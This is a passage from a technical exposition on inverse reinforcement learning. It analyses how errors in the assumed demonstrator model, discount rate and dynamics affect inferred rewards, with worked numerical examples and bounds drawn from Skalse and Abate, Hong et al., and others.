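The grid looks much better if the learner can also watch what the demonstrator does after moving up. Suppose that the move leads to a cell where she takes one of two prizes, worth $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, while the alternative leads to a prize worth 6. Let her be a maximal causal entropy demonstrator with $\alpha=1$. In a deterministic world without discounting, such a demonstrator follows each complete path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log-probability of the path to the prize worth $\theta$ is

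$$\theta-\log\big(e^{\theta}+e^{10-\theta}+e^{6}\big).$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in $\theta$, so this expression is concave, and the same holds for the other two paths. The log-probability of the first move alone is not concave. On the range from 0 to 10, the loss for whole paths has a curvature of at least 0.018, which makes $2/c$ about 112, with the divergence now summed over the steps of a path. The second choice adds the missing curvature because it shows which prize she was after.

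Something similar is true whenever the demonstrator model is maximal causal entropy and the reward is linear, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where the features $\phi$ are known quantities such as minutes spent driving or cups of coffee bought. Take a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Let $J^*(\theta)$ be the highest total of expected reward and entropy bonus that any policy can reach, and let $\phi(\pi^*)$ be the features that the demonstrator collects on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the expected loss over a trajectory satisfies

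$$\alpha\,\ell(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(\pi^*).$$

The identity comes from summing $-\alpha\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)$ along a path. In each state, this term equals the soft value of the state, minus the reward, minus the expected soft value of the next state. In the sum, each state's value cancels against the expected value from the step before, except for the difference between the value the demonstrator reached and the value she could expect. This difference is due to chance and averages to zero whatever policy she follows, provided the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

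For each fixed policy, the expected reward plus entropy bonus is an affine function of $\theta$. $J^*$ is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting another affine function. The expected loss is therefore convex even where the log-probabilities of single actions are not concave, and even if the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model. With discounting, the likelihood of each action needs the weight $\gamma^t$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the discounted problem for a finite number of steps. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves by duality that linear rewards give a concave likelihood problem, so any stationary point is a global optimum.

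The bound needs strong convexity, not just convexity, which makes Skalse and Abate's other objection relevant, that a unique best-fitting reward does not exist in most real cases. At the counter with coffee, tea and juice, adding the same amount to all three rewards changes no choice. If all three are unknown parameters, the loss is flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for linear rewards under maximal causal entropy, the loss has zero curvature in a direction at a given parameter exactly when moving in that direction leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. These flat directions are the same at every $\theta$, so a learner can remove them, for instance by fixing the reward for juice at zero, and apply the bound to the remaining parameters. On any closed and bounded set of those parameters, $c$ is positive.

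Non-uniqueness therefore limits which errors the bound covers, but the bound still holds. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has the same limit in a related problem, where the learner infers a reward from comparisons using an inexact model of a partly hidden world. Its strong-convexity argument bounds the error only in directions that the data cover. In those directions, the part of the error due to wrong beliefs about the hidden state shrinks as the square root of the belief error. This rate arises because the learner adds a penalty whose size depends on the belief error.

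Linear rewards also largely answer the objection that the condition is opaque. The curvature of $J^*$ is $\alpha$ times the Fisher information of the demonstrator's trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write it as a sum over time steps, where each step's contribution depends on how much the expected future features vary with the action taken at that step. A learner can compute this from their own model before collecting any data, and see which parameters will be hard to infer from the demonstrations.

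With a finite record and random transitions, convexity can fail because chance outcomes no longer average out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a world with two steps, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions $a$ and $b$. The demonstrator starts in $x$. Action $a$ always takes her to $y$, while $b$ leads to either state with equal probability. Only the second step is rewarded, with $\theta_x$ for $a$ in $x$, $\theta_y$ for $a$ in $y$, and nothing for $b$. The record is a single trajectory in which she chose $b$, landed in $y$, and then chose $a$. With $\alpha=1$, the trajectory's negative log-likelihood is as follows.

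| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 |

The midpoint fits worse than either end, so the loss is not convex. A local search for the best reward could therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the global one, and that error would not come from the demonstrator model.

The learner can avoid this by minimising $J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi$ instead, where $\hat\phi$ is the average feature vector in the record. This loss is convex for any record, and with unlimited data the parameters that minimise it also maximise the likelihood. At a minimum inside the permitted set, the model's predicted features equal $\hat\phi$. Gleave and Toyer start from this matching condition and derive the reward parameters as its Lagrange multipliers.

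Feature matching also gives a bound without a square root. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest curvature of $J^*$ between the true and the inferred parameters. The slope of $J^*$ at any $\theta$ is the vector of features that the model predicts there, and a slope that changes at a rate of at least $\lambda$ cannot stay nearly the same over a long distance. With unlimited data it follows that

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\,\big\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\tilde\pi_{\theta^*})\big\|_2,$$

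where $\phi(\tilde\pi_{\theta^*})$ are the features that the model predicts at the true reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) has a parallel inequality in which the curvature comes from a penalty on the reward, and the gap is between the situations that an imitator and the expert visit. For a misspecified demonstrator model, the inequality implies that a bias matters only as far as it changes the totals of the features. A commuter who takes the detour more often on Mondays and correspondingly less often on Fridays, for reasons that the model ignores, leaves the inferred margin unchanged if the features count only detours.

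## Small errors in the assumed discount rate or dynamics

A learner can correctly model how the demonstrator chooses among actions but still be wrong about how steeply she discounts the future or where she expects her actions to lead. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount rate or dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one in STARC distance. Hong and colleagues prove that the change these errors cause in the demonstrator's policy shrinks to zero as the errors do. The results are compatible because a tiny error badly distorts the inferred reward only when some rewards are enormous or the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. A learner who can exclude both cases again has a guarantee.

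Such errors are hard to avoid. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ widely, and Skalse and Abate say that researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

### Rewards that match at one discount rate only

Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of $\gamma_1$, the demonstrator uses $\gamma_2$, and STARC compares the true and inferred rewards at $\gamma_3$. Theorem 4 of Skalse and Abate covers every demonstrator model whose policies stay the same under potential shaping at the model's own discount rate, including the optimality, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. If $\gamma_1\neq\gamma_2$, such a model is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, whatever $\gamma_3$ is. The environment only needs to have at least one state where the choice of action affects where the demonstrator goes next.

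They explain the mechanism with three states, where the agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. The commuter's world has this form if the café is always open and only one street leads on from it. The direct route is worth 5, as before. Shaping with a potential of $x$ at the café adds $\gamma_1x$ to the reward for reaching it and subtracts $x$ from the reward for driving on. The table shows the effect for $\gamma_1=0.90$ and potentials of 1,000 and −1,000.

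| Potential at the café | Home to café | Café to office | Detour's worth at 0.90 | Detour's worth at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 10 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 897 | −990 | 6 | 15.9 |
| −1,000 | −903 | 1,010 | 6 | −4.1 |

The two changes cancel at a rate of 0.90, since $900-0.90\cdot1000=0$, but at 0.89 they change the detour's value by $900-0.89\cdot1000=10$. In general, the detour's value shifts by the difference between the rates times $x$, and $x$ can be as large as we like.

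Suppose the commuter discounts at 0.90 but the learner believes she discounts at 0.89. She drives the same way under all three rewards, so he infers from each that the detour is better by 1 at a rate of 0.89. But if her potential is −1,000, her actual reward makes the direct route better by 9.1 at that rate. Because there is only one decision, two rewards that disagree about it rank all policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

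### Rewards that match under one set of probabilities only

Theorem 5 gives a similar result for transition probabilities. No model that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged is $\epsilon$-robust to errors in these probabilities for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, however small the errors.

The original café, which is open half of all mornings, shows why. The commuter gets 1 on arrival if it is open and 2 if it is shut. Change these rewards to −99 and 102. If both outcomes have probability one half, the detour is still worth 6. If the café is open on 51 per cent of mornings, the detour is worth

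$$0.51\,(-99+0.9\cdot10)+0.49\cdot102=4.08,$$

and the direct route is better. With the original rewards it would have been worth 6.08. Skalse and Abate show that by choosing the two rewards suitably, one can leave the average under one set of probabilities as it was and give the average under the other set any value at all. The two sets need to differ for only one action in one state. The reward can then make the value of a policy depend mainly on how often the demonstrator takes that action, and an indistinguishable reward can make it depend mainly on how seldom she does.

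Their second example is a square grid whose edges wrap around. In the deterministic version, an agent who chooses "right" moves right. In the slippery version, she moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other three actions slip in the same way. Two rewards depend only on the direction in which she actually moves. The following numbers fit the description:

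| Movement | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

Under both rewards, choosing "right" on the slippery grid earns 1 on average, because $(-1+2+2)/3=1$, while "left" earns −1 and "up" or "down" earns 0. The two rewards therefore produce identical behaviour. On the deterministic grid the agent never moves diagonally, so $R_1$ favours going right and $R_2$ favours going left.

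These two grids differ a lot, so the example looks less alarming than the theorem. If moves slip only 1 per cent of the time, $R_2$ can still match $R_1$ on the slippery grid and oppose it on the deterministic one, but it must then assign a reward of 199 to moving diagonally right.

### What the proof shows

Take a potential $\Phi$, and let $R^\dagger(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ be what shaping at a rate $\gamma$ adds to a reward. A model that assumes $\gamma$ gives $R$ and $R+\alpha R^\dagger$ the same policy for every number $\alpha$. At a different rate $\gamma_3$, we may subtract $\gamma_3\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ without consequence, and what remains of $R^\dagger$ is

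$$(\gamma-\gamma_3)\,\Phi(s'),$$

a payment for arriving in certain states. If actions affect where the demonstrator arrives, some choice of $\Phi$ makes this payment non-trivial. (The lemma in the published proof omits the requirement that $R^\dagger$ be non-trivial, without which the zero reward would satisfy it, but the theorem relies on it.) The rewards $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ then lead to the same policy under $\gamma$, and they are 1 apart at $\gamma_3$.

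Since $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ differ, $\gamma_3$ cannot equal both. If $\gamma_3\neq\gamma_1$, we build $R^\dagger$ from $\gamma_1$. The learner's model then predicts the same behaviour for $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$, which violates condition 2 of robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 1. If $\gamma_3=\gamma_1$, we build $R^\dagger$ from $\gamma_2$. The demonstrator then behaves identically under $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$, so the learner infers the same reward from both. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. The proof of Theorem 5 has the same two cases, with redistribution in place of shaping.

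For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, we can raise the limit from 0.5 to 1, although Skalse and Abate do not. Let $\gamma_3=\gamma_1$, and build $R^\dagger$ from $\gamma_2$. Both models can produce any policy that gives every action some positive probability, so there is a true reward $R$ for which the demonstrator behaves as the learner would expect from someone with reward $-R^\dagger$. Adding a large multiple of $R^\dagger$ to $R$ does not change her behaviour, so the learner still infers $-R^\dagger$ or an equivalent. But as that multiple grows, the direction of her true reward at $\gamma_3$ approaches that of $R^\dagger$, and the distance approaches 1.

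All the damage comes from pairs of rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour. A learner with a perfect model has the same problem if he uses the inferred reward at a discount rate other than the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate had already shown in 2023 that, with or without misspecification, none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies after a change of discount rate or dynamics. The theorems therefore concern non-identifiability as much as misspecification. Misspecification also leaves the learner with no safe rate at which to judge the reward, whereas with a correct model he could use the demonstrator's rate, which he knows.

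The 2023 paper also suggests that the ordering of policies will "presumably be similar" if the assumed parameters are close to the true ones. Theorems 4 and 5 refute this for unrestricted rewards.

### How far the behaviour moves

Hong and colleagues ask how much a wrong parameter changes the demonstrator's policy when the reward stays fixed. Their demonstrator chooses actions using soft action values, as in the maximal causal entropy model with $\alpha=1$, but she computes them with transition probabilities $P^*$ or a discount rate $\gamma^*$ that differ from the $\tilde P$ and $\tilde\gamma$ that the learner assumes.

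One such bias is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their power over chance events. Hong and colleagues model it by raising every transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. In their gridworlds, a move goes in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, $n=2$ describes a demonstrator who believes this happens only 6 per cent of the time.

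Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest summed absolute difference between $P^*$ and $\tilde P$ for any one state and action. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, Corollary 4 bounds the weighted policy divergence by

$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Corollary 5 concerns a wrong discount rate, and its bound is

$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

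The proofs trace the error through the recursion for action values. Wrong probabilities for a single step change an action value by at most $\Delta_P$ times the largest value of any state, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The demonstrator repeats the mistake at every later step, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The published argument has a gap, because soft values include the entropy bonus and can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $\log|\mathcal A|$ from every reward closes the gap, because it brings the soft values back within the limit without changing any policy.

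The constants are very large. The gridworlds have a discount rate of 0.98, five actions and a highest reward of 3, so the bound on the divergence is

$$\frac{2\cdot5\cdot3}{0.02^2}\,\Delta_P=75{,}000\,\Delta_P.$$

If the demonstrator believes that moves go astray 29 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent, $\Delta_P$ is 0.02 and the corollary bounds the divergence at 1,500. But the divergence in these worlds cannot exceed about 152. This is because rewards lie between 0 and 3, so the values of any two actions differ by at most 150 and the worst action has a probability of at least $e^{-150}/5$. The corollary is therefore informative only if the demonstrator's belief is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the truth.

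### The divergence is quadratic in small biases

A linear bound is also of the wrong order for small biases, as a short calculation shows. (It is not in Hong and colleagues' paper.) Fix a state, let $D(a)=Q^*(a)-\tilde Q(a)$ be the difference between the demonstrator's action values and the ones that the learner's model attributes to her, and let $\bar D$ be the average of $D$ under her policy. Writing out the KL divergence between the two exponential policies gives

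$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\log\sum_a\pi^*(a)\,e^{-(D(a)-\bar D)}.$$

By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, the right-hand side is at most one eighth of the squared range of $D$. If no action value is off by more than $d$, the range is at most $2d$, and so

$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\le\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

The recursion that underlies the corollaries also shows that $d$ is at most proportional to the error in the parameter. Halving a small bias therefore cuts the bound on the divergence to a quarter.

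This improves the guarantee for the reward as well. With plentiful, representative data, the squared error in the reward parameters is at most $2/c$ times the divergence, where $c$ is the curvature of the learner's expected loss. It follows that

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2\le\frac{d}{\sqrt c}.$$

The error in the reward thus shrinks in proportion to the bias, whereas the published corollaries imply only that it shrinks with the square root of the bias.

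In the gridworlds, $d$ is at most $7{,}500\,\Delta_P$. For $\Delta_P=0.0001$, the quadratic bound is 0.28 and the linear bound is 7.5. The linear bound is smaller above $\Delta_P\approx0.0027$, but neither is useful there. Both bounds assume the worst case, in which the errors at every future step add up in the same direction.

Inference looks much more accurate in a more ordinary case. At a fork, one road leads to a prize of 1 after five steps, and the other leads to a prize of $\theta$ after thirty. The true $\theta$ is 3, the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.97, the learner assumes 0.98, and both use $\beta=1$.

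| | Demonstrator (0.97) | Learner's model (0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the near prize | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| Present value of the far prize | 1.203 | 1.636 |
| Probability of the far road | 58.5% | 67.5% |

The divergence at the fork is 0.0178. The two margins differ by 0.388, and the quadratic bound, one eighth of the square of that difference, is 0.0188, which is nearly exact. Corollary 5 gives an upper bound of 200.

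The learner infers from the 58.5 per cent that $\theta$ is 2.29. If he knows that $\theta$ lies between 1 and 4, the curvature is at least 0.051, and the bound from the actual divergence is 0.84. The real error is 0.71. He still ranks the far prize above the near one at either discount rate. A mistake of 0.01 in the discount rate can cause an error this large because small changes in a rate near 1 greatly change how far ahead a discounter looks. The usual measure of this, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 50 steps at 0.98 and 33 at 0.97.

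### Large rewards and weak preferences

The corollaries describe how a fixed reward produces behaviour, and Theorems 4 and 5 describe how behaviour determines the inferred reward. They could conflict only through the linear error bound, which converts a small divergence into a small error in the inferred reward parameters. That bound does not constrain the counterexamples. If the rewards for both legs of the detour are unknown, the loss is flat in the direction of potential shaping and the bound is infinite. The divergence also need not be small, because the corollaries multiply the error in the discount rate or dynamics by $R_{\max}$. With rewards of about 1,000 and an error of 0.01, the product is 10.

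In the three-state world, whether a small error can reverse a preference depends on the size of the rewards. If driving on from the café earns $r$, an error of $\Delta\gamma$ in the discount rate changes the value of the detour by $r\,\Delta\gamma$. To reverse a preference of 1, $r$ must be at least 100 in size when the error is 0.01, and at least 1,000 when it is 0.001. Smaller errors in the dynamics also require larger rewards. On the grid, the reward for diagonal moves rises from 199 to 1,999 if moves slip 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. If no reward in the three-state world exceeds 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the strength of the preference by at most 0.1, so the learner correctly infers the direction of any preference stronger than that.

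Limiting the size of rewards is not enough by itself. Suppose the commuter earns 0.9 for reaching the café, −1 for driving on and nothing for the direct route. At a discount rate of 0.90 the two routes are equally good, and at 0.89 the detour is better by 0.01. With all the signs reversed, the detour is worse by 0.01 at 0.89. Both sets of rewards are small and produce the same behaviour at 0.90, but the STARC distance between them at 0.89 is 1, the maximum. As with perturbations of the policy, the distance can be large even when the preferences are very weak. The learner therefore also needs a lower limit on the strength of the demonstrator's preferences.

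With both limits we can prove a general bound. The following argument comes neither from Skalse and Abate nor from Hong and colleagues. Suppose that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong only about the discount rate. The policy shows how far each action falls short of the best one,

$$A(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a'),$$

so the inferred reward $R_h$ has the same shortfalls at the learner's rate $\gamma_1$ as the true reward $R^*$ has at the demonstrator's rate $\gamma_2$. Write $V_h(s)$ for the optimal value of state $s$ under $R_h$ at rate $\gamma_1$. Judged at $\gamma_2$, and ignoring shaping and redistribution, the two rewards are

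$$R^*\;\simeq\;A(s,a),\qquad R_h\;\simeq\;A(s,a)+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)V_h(s').$$

The extra term is small when the error in the rate is small and $V_h$ has a limit, which is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma_1)$ if the learner considers only rewards up to $R_{\max}$. Let $N$ be the number of entries in the reward function, and let $m$ be the length of $c(R^*)$, the smallest reward equivalent to the true one. Projecting onto smallest equivalents never increases a distance, and scaling to length 1 magnifies it by at most $2/m$. Halving the result, as STARC does, gives

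$$d_{\mathcal R}(R^*,R_h)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt N\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_1)\,m}\;|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|.$$

If the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities instead, the same bound holds with $\Delta_P$ in place of $|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|$. The guess made in 2023 was therefore right for rewards of limited size and preferences of a certain strength.

The bound compares the rewards at the demonstrator's parameters. A comparison at the learner's parameters works the same way, with the values of the true reward in place of $V_h$. Neither comparison covers a third environment whose discount rate or dynamics are quite different from both the demonstrator's and the learner's. If the learner uses the reward there, shaping and redistribution can mislead him even if his model was perfect. When we judge at the demonstrator's parameters, assuming that the *true* reward is moderate is not enough, because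 $V_h$ is computed from the inferred reward. The learner must also refuse to infer extreme rewards, which he can control.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might remove the counterexamples, but note that this helps only if the true reward function is in the set. In their 2023 paper, they argue that the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal if only a single transition is rewarded. This is true when every action has a certain outcome, since the best policy is always to reach the reward as fast as possible. It can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a gamble wins the reward after one step with probability one half, while a slow route wins it for certain after ten. At a discount rate of 0.90, the gamble is worth 0.45 of the reward and the slow route 0.35, but at 0.95 the slow route is better, by 0.60 to 0.48.

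A learner can also use an algorithm that is less sensitive to wrong dynamics, such as the one Luca Viano and colleagues proposed in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021). Skalse and Abate cite this paper as an example of the methods that their results show are needed. They leave open whether something like Theorem 4 also holds for hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount from one period to the next is steep at first and then flattens. Many behavioural scientists think hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant rate does.

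### Why a wrong temperature is different

A learner who assumes an inverse temperature of $\beta_1$ when the truth is $\beta_2$ only multiplies every inferred reward by $\beta_2/\beta_1$, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. A wrong discount rate multiplies the present value of a reward $k$ steps away by the $k$-th power of the ratio of the assumed rate to the true one, so the error grows with distance. At the fork, replacing 0.98 with 0.97 cuts the present value of the near prize by 5 per cent and that of the far prize by 26 per cent.

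Skalse and Abate's long version shows that this exception holds even if the error in $\beta$ depends on the reward, provided that $\beta$ is the same in every state. For example, a demonstrator may be more careful when more is at stake overall. The exception covers the entropy weight $\alpha$ in the same way.

They also explain why to expect such an exception. If a continuous model did not depend on the scale of rewards, it would give $R$ the same policy as $R/10$, $R/100$ and so on, and by continuity the same policy as the zero reward. Every reward would then lead to the same behaviour. A useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale somewhere, although scale has no effect on the ordering of policies. In the standard models, a wrong noise parameter has the same effect as a change of scale, so it does not affect the STARC distance.

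Squared parameter distance does not ignore it. If the reward is linear in its parameters and they are identified, the error has length

$$\left|\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}-1\right|\cdot\|\theta^*\|_2.$$

The scale of the inferred reward matters if the learner adds that reward to something else. A taxi dispatcher who chooses a route by summing two passengers' inferred rewards will favour the passenger whose inverse temperature he has underestimated, because he attributes her consistency to strong preferences.

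## Bounds from action probabilities, regularised rewards and sets of rewards

A learner who knows the discount rate and the dynamics can invert the maximal causal entropy model with a formula instead of a search. In this formula, errors in the probabilities of rare actions distort the inferred reward most. Several methods limit this distortion, but each loses some information about what the demonstrator wants.

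### The reward as a log-probability

Let $V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^S(s,a)/\alpha}$ be the soft value of a state. A maximal causal entropy demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $e^{(Q^S(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$. Taking the logarithm and writing out $Q^S$ gives the expected immediate reward of the action:

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also prove the converse. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of a number $V(s)$ for each state, the formula yields exactly one reward under which the policy is optimal and the chosen numbers are its soft values.

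The maximal causal entropy commuter with $\alpha=1$ takes the detour on 79 per cent of mornings and picks each street from the café with equal probability. Two choices of $V$ give the following rewards.

| Soft values (home, café, office) | Direct route | Detour, on arrival | Each street from the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.55, 10.69, 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.55 | −0.24 | −0.69 |

The first row is her true reward, and the second is a reward that would produce the same behaviour if she ignored the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the values as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator. They also explain the ambiguity by counting the reward's $nk$ entries, for $n$ states and $k$ actions, against the policy's $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. Changing these numbers is the same as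 potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps, where the reward is also free in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

With $V$ fixed, an error in the policy affects the inferred reward only through $\alpha\log\pi$, so a small change in a probability $p$ changes that reward by about $\alpha/p$ times that change, as in a world with one state. Suppose a customer choosing between coffee and tea orders tea 0.09 percentage points more often than the model with $\alpha=1$ predicts from her true reward.

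| Actual share of tea | Predicted share | Error in the inferred reward difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.91% | 0.0036 | 0.0000016 |
| 10% | 9.91% | 0.010 | 0.0000045 |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.095 | 0.000044 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.30 | 0.0014 |

In the last row coffee is worth 9.21 more to her than tea, but the learner infers 6.91.

The formula also gives a bound on the STARC distance in worlds with many states. If $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that the model predicts at the true reward, the inferred and the true reward are equivalent to $\alpha\log\pi^*$ and $\alpha\log\tilde\pi$. With $m$ again the length of $c(R^*)$, it follows that

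$$d_{\mathcal R}(R^*,R_h)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\,\big\|\log\pi^*-\log\tilde\pi\big\|_2,$$

where the norm runs over all entries of the reward function.

A learner who wants the values as well needs a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward under two discount rates, or under two sets of transition probabilities, determines it up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough. In practice, the accuracy depends on how much they differ. Suppose the commuter gets −3 for reaching a café that is always open, 10 for then driving on by the only street, and 5 for taking the direct route instead. The detour beats the direct route by a margin of 1 at a discount rate of 0.9 and ties with it at 0.8. Dividing the change in the margin by the change in the rate recovers the reward of 10 for driving on. If a flaw in the demonstrator model shifts each inferred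 margin by up to 0.01, the error in this reward is at most 0.2, but it could be as large as 2 if the rates were 0.90 and 0.89.

### Averaging over the demonstrator's own actions

The factor $1/p$ disappears if we weight each error by how often the demonstrator takes the action. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do this by choosing the reward compatible with a policy that has the smallest mean square over the situations the demonstrator visits. This resembles the first step of STARC, except that frequent situations get more weight.

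Their Theorem 4.5 concerns a learner who estimates the policy from a single long record and then applies the formula. Let $p_{\min}$ be a lower limit on every action probability in every policy that he considers. With high probability, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times

$$\alpha^2\Big(\log\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big)$$

times the sum of two terms. One is the KL divergence (plus any penalty) that remains at the best policy he considers, and the other is a sampling error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for a record of $N$ steps. If no two of the $k$ action values in a state differ by more than $\Gamma$, then every action has a probability of at least $1/(1+(k-1)e^{\Gamma/\alpha})$. The logarithm therefore grows only linearly with the range of the action values.

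The theorem assumes that the demonstrator really follows the maximal causal entropy model. The two main steps of its proof also work for a demonstrator who does not, although Belomestny and colleagues do not use them this way. The smallest compatible rewards are projections of $\alpha\log\pi^*$ and $\alpha\log\tilde\pi$, and a projection never increases a distance. And for any two distributions whose ratio never exceeds $M$, the average squared log-ratio is at most $\log M+2$ times the KL divergence. Together these give

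$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_h-R^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\alpha^2\Big(\log\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $R_h$ and $R^*$ are the smallest compatible versions of the two rewards, $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability under $\tilde\pi$, and the averages are taken over the demonstrator's long-run behaviour.

For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by at most 10, the factor in front of the divergence is 12, compared with 44,000 for squared parameter distance. The factor is smaller because this measure of error is more lenient. In the last row of the customer's table, the average squared error is 0.0053, well within the bound of 0.016. The learner still misjudges her preference between the drinks by 2.30, but she orders tea only once in 1,000 visits, so this error adds little to the average. This kind of guarantee suits a machine that will face the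 same choices as the demonstrator, but it is much less useful for one that must decide what to bring when the coffee has run out.

### Penalising the reward

A learner can also make the inference less sensitive by adding a penalty $\psi(r)$ to the objective, which pulls the estimate towards some default reward. *Beyond Imitation* contains a bound for this case. Write $\rho_E$ for how often the expert takes each action in each state, $\rho_\pi$ for the same frequencies under a policy $\pi$, and $H(\pi)$ for the policy's total entropy. The learner looks for the reward that maximises, and the policy that minimises,

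$$\langle\rho_E-\rho_\pi,\,r\rangle-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

Let $r^*$ be the reward at the solution, and $\hat r(\pi)$ the best reward against some other policy $\pi$. If $\psi$ curves upward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, Theorem 2 of the paper gives

$$\|\hat r(\pi)-r^*\|\;\le\;\frac1\mu\,\|\rho_\pi-\rho_E\|_*.$$

The two norms are dual to each other. For instance, if we measure rewards by their largest entry, we must measure frequencies by the sum of their absolute differences.

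The proof compares the gradients of the penalty at two rewards, which differ by at least $\mu$ times the distance between the rewards. At the best reward against $\pi$, the gradient equals $\rho_E-\rho_\pi$. The published proof mistakenly sets the gradient at $r^*$ to zero, on the grounds that the policy at the solution visits the same situations as the expert. A zero gradient would make $r^*$ the minimum of the penalty, whatever the expert did. With $\psi(r)=\tfrac\mu2\|r\|_2^2$, the inferred reward would be zero for every expert, and the matching policy would be as random as possible. The inequality becomes correct in general if we replace $\rho_E$ with the frequencies of the policy at the solution, which differ from the expert's.

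For a misspecified demonstrator model, a related bound is more useful. It follows from the convexity of $J^*(r)$, the highest total of expected reward and entropy that any policy can reach. The penalised reward minimises

$$J^*(r)-\langle\rho_E,r\rangle+\psi(r),$$

and this expression curves upward at a rate of at least $\mu$. If a bias changes the expert's frequencies from $\rho_E$ to $\rho_E'$, the penalised reward therefore moves by at most $\|\rho_E'-\rho_E\|_*/\mu$. The bound holds however rare the actions are, and it requires no limit on the size of the true reward.

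The cost is a bias of the learner's own. For the customer with two drinks, the quadratic penalty gives the following reward differences.

| Penalty constant $\mu$ | True difference 1 | True difference 9.21 | True difference 9.21, tea at 0.1% instead of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.21 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Even the weakest penalty reduces the effect of the unexpected tea orders from 2.30 to 0.04. But it also shrinks a preference of 9.21 to 3.91, which is a larger error than the one it prevents. More data does not remove this bias if $\mu$ stays fixed. Because strong preferences shrink more than weak ones, a penalty can also change how the inferred reward ranks some mixtures of three or more drinks. The guarantee is that small errors will barely change the penalised reward the learner finds, but this reward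 may be far from what the demonstrator wants.

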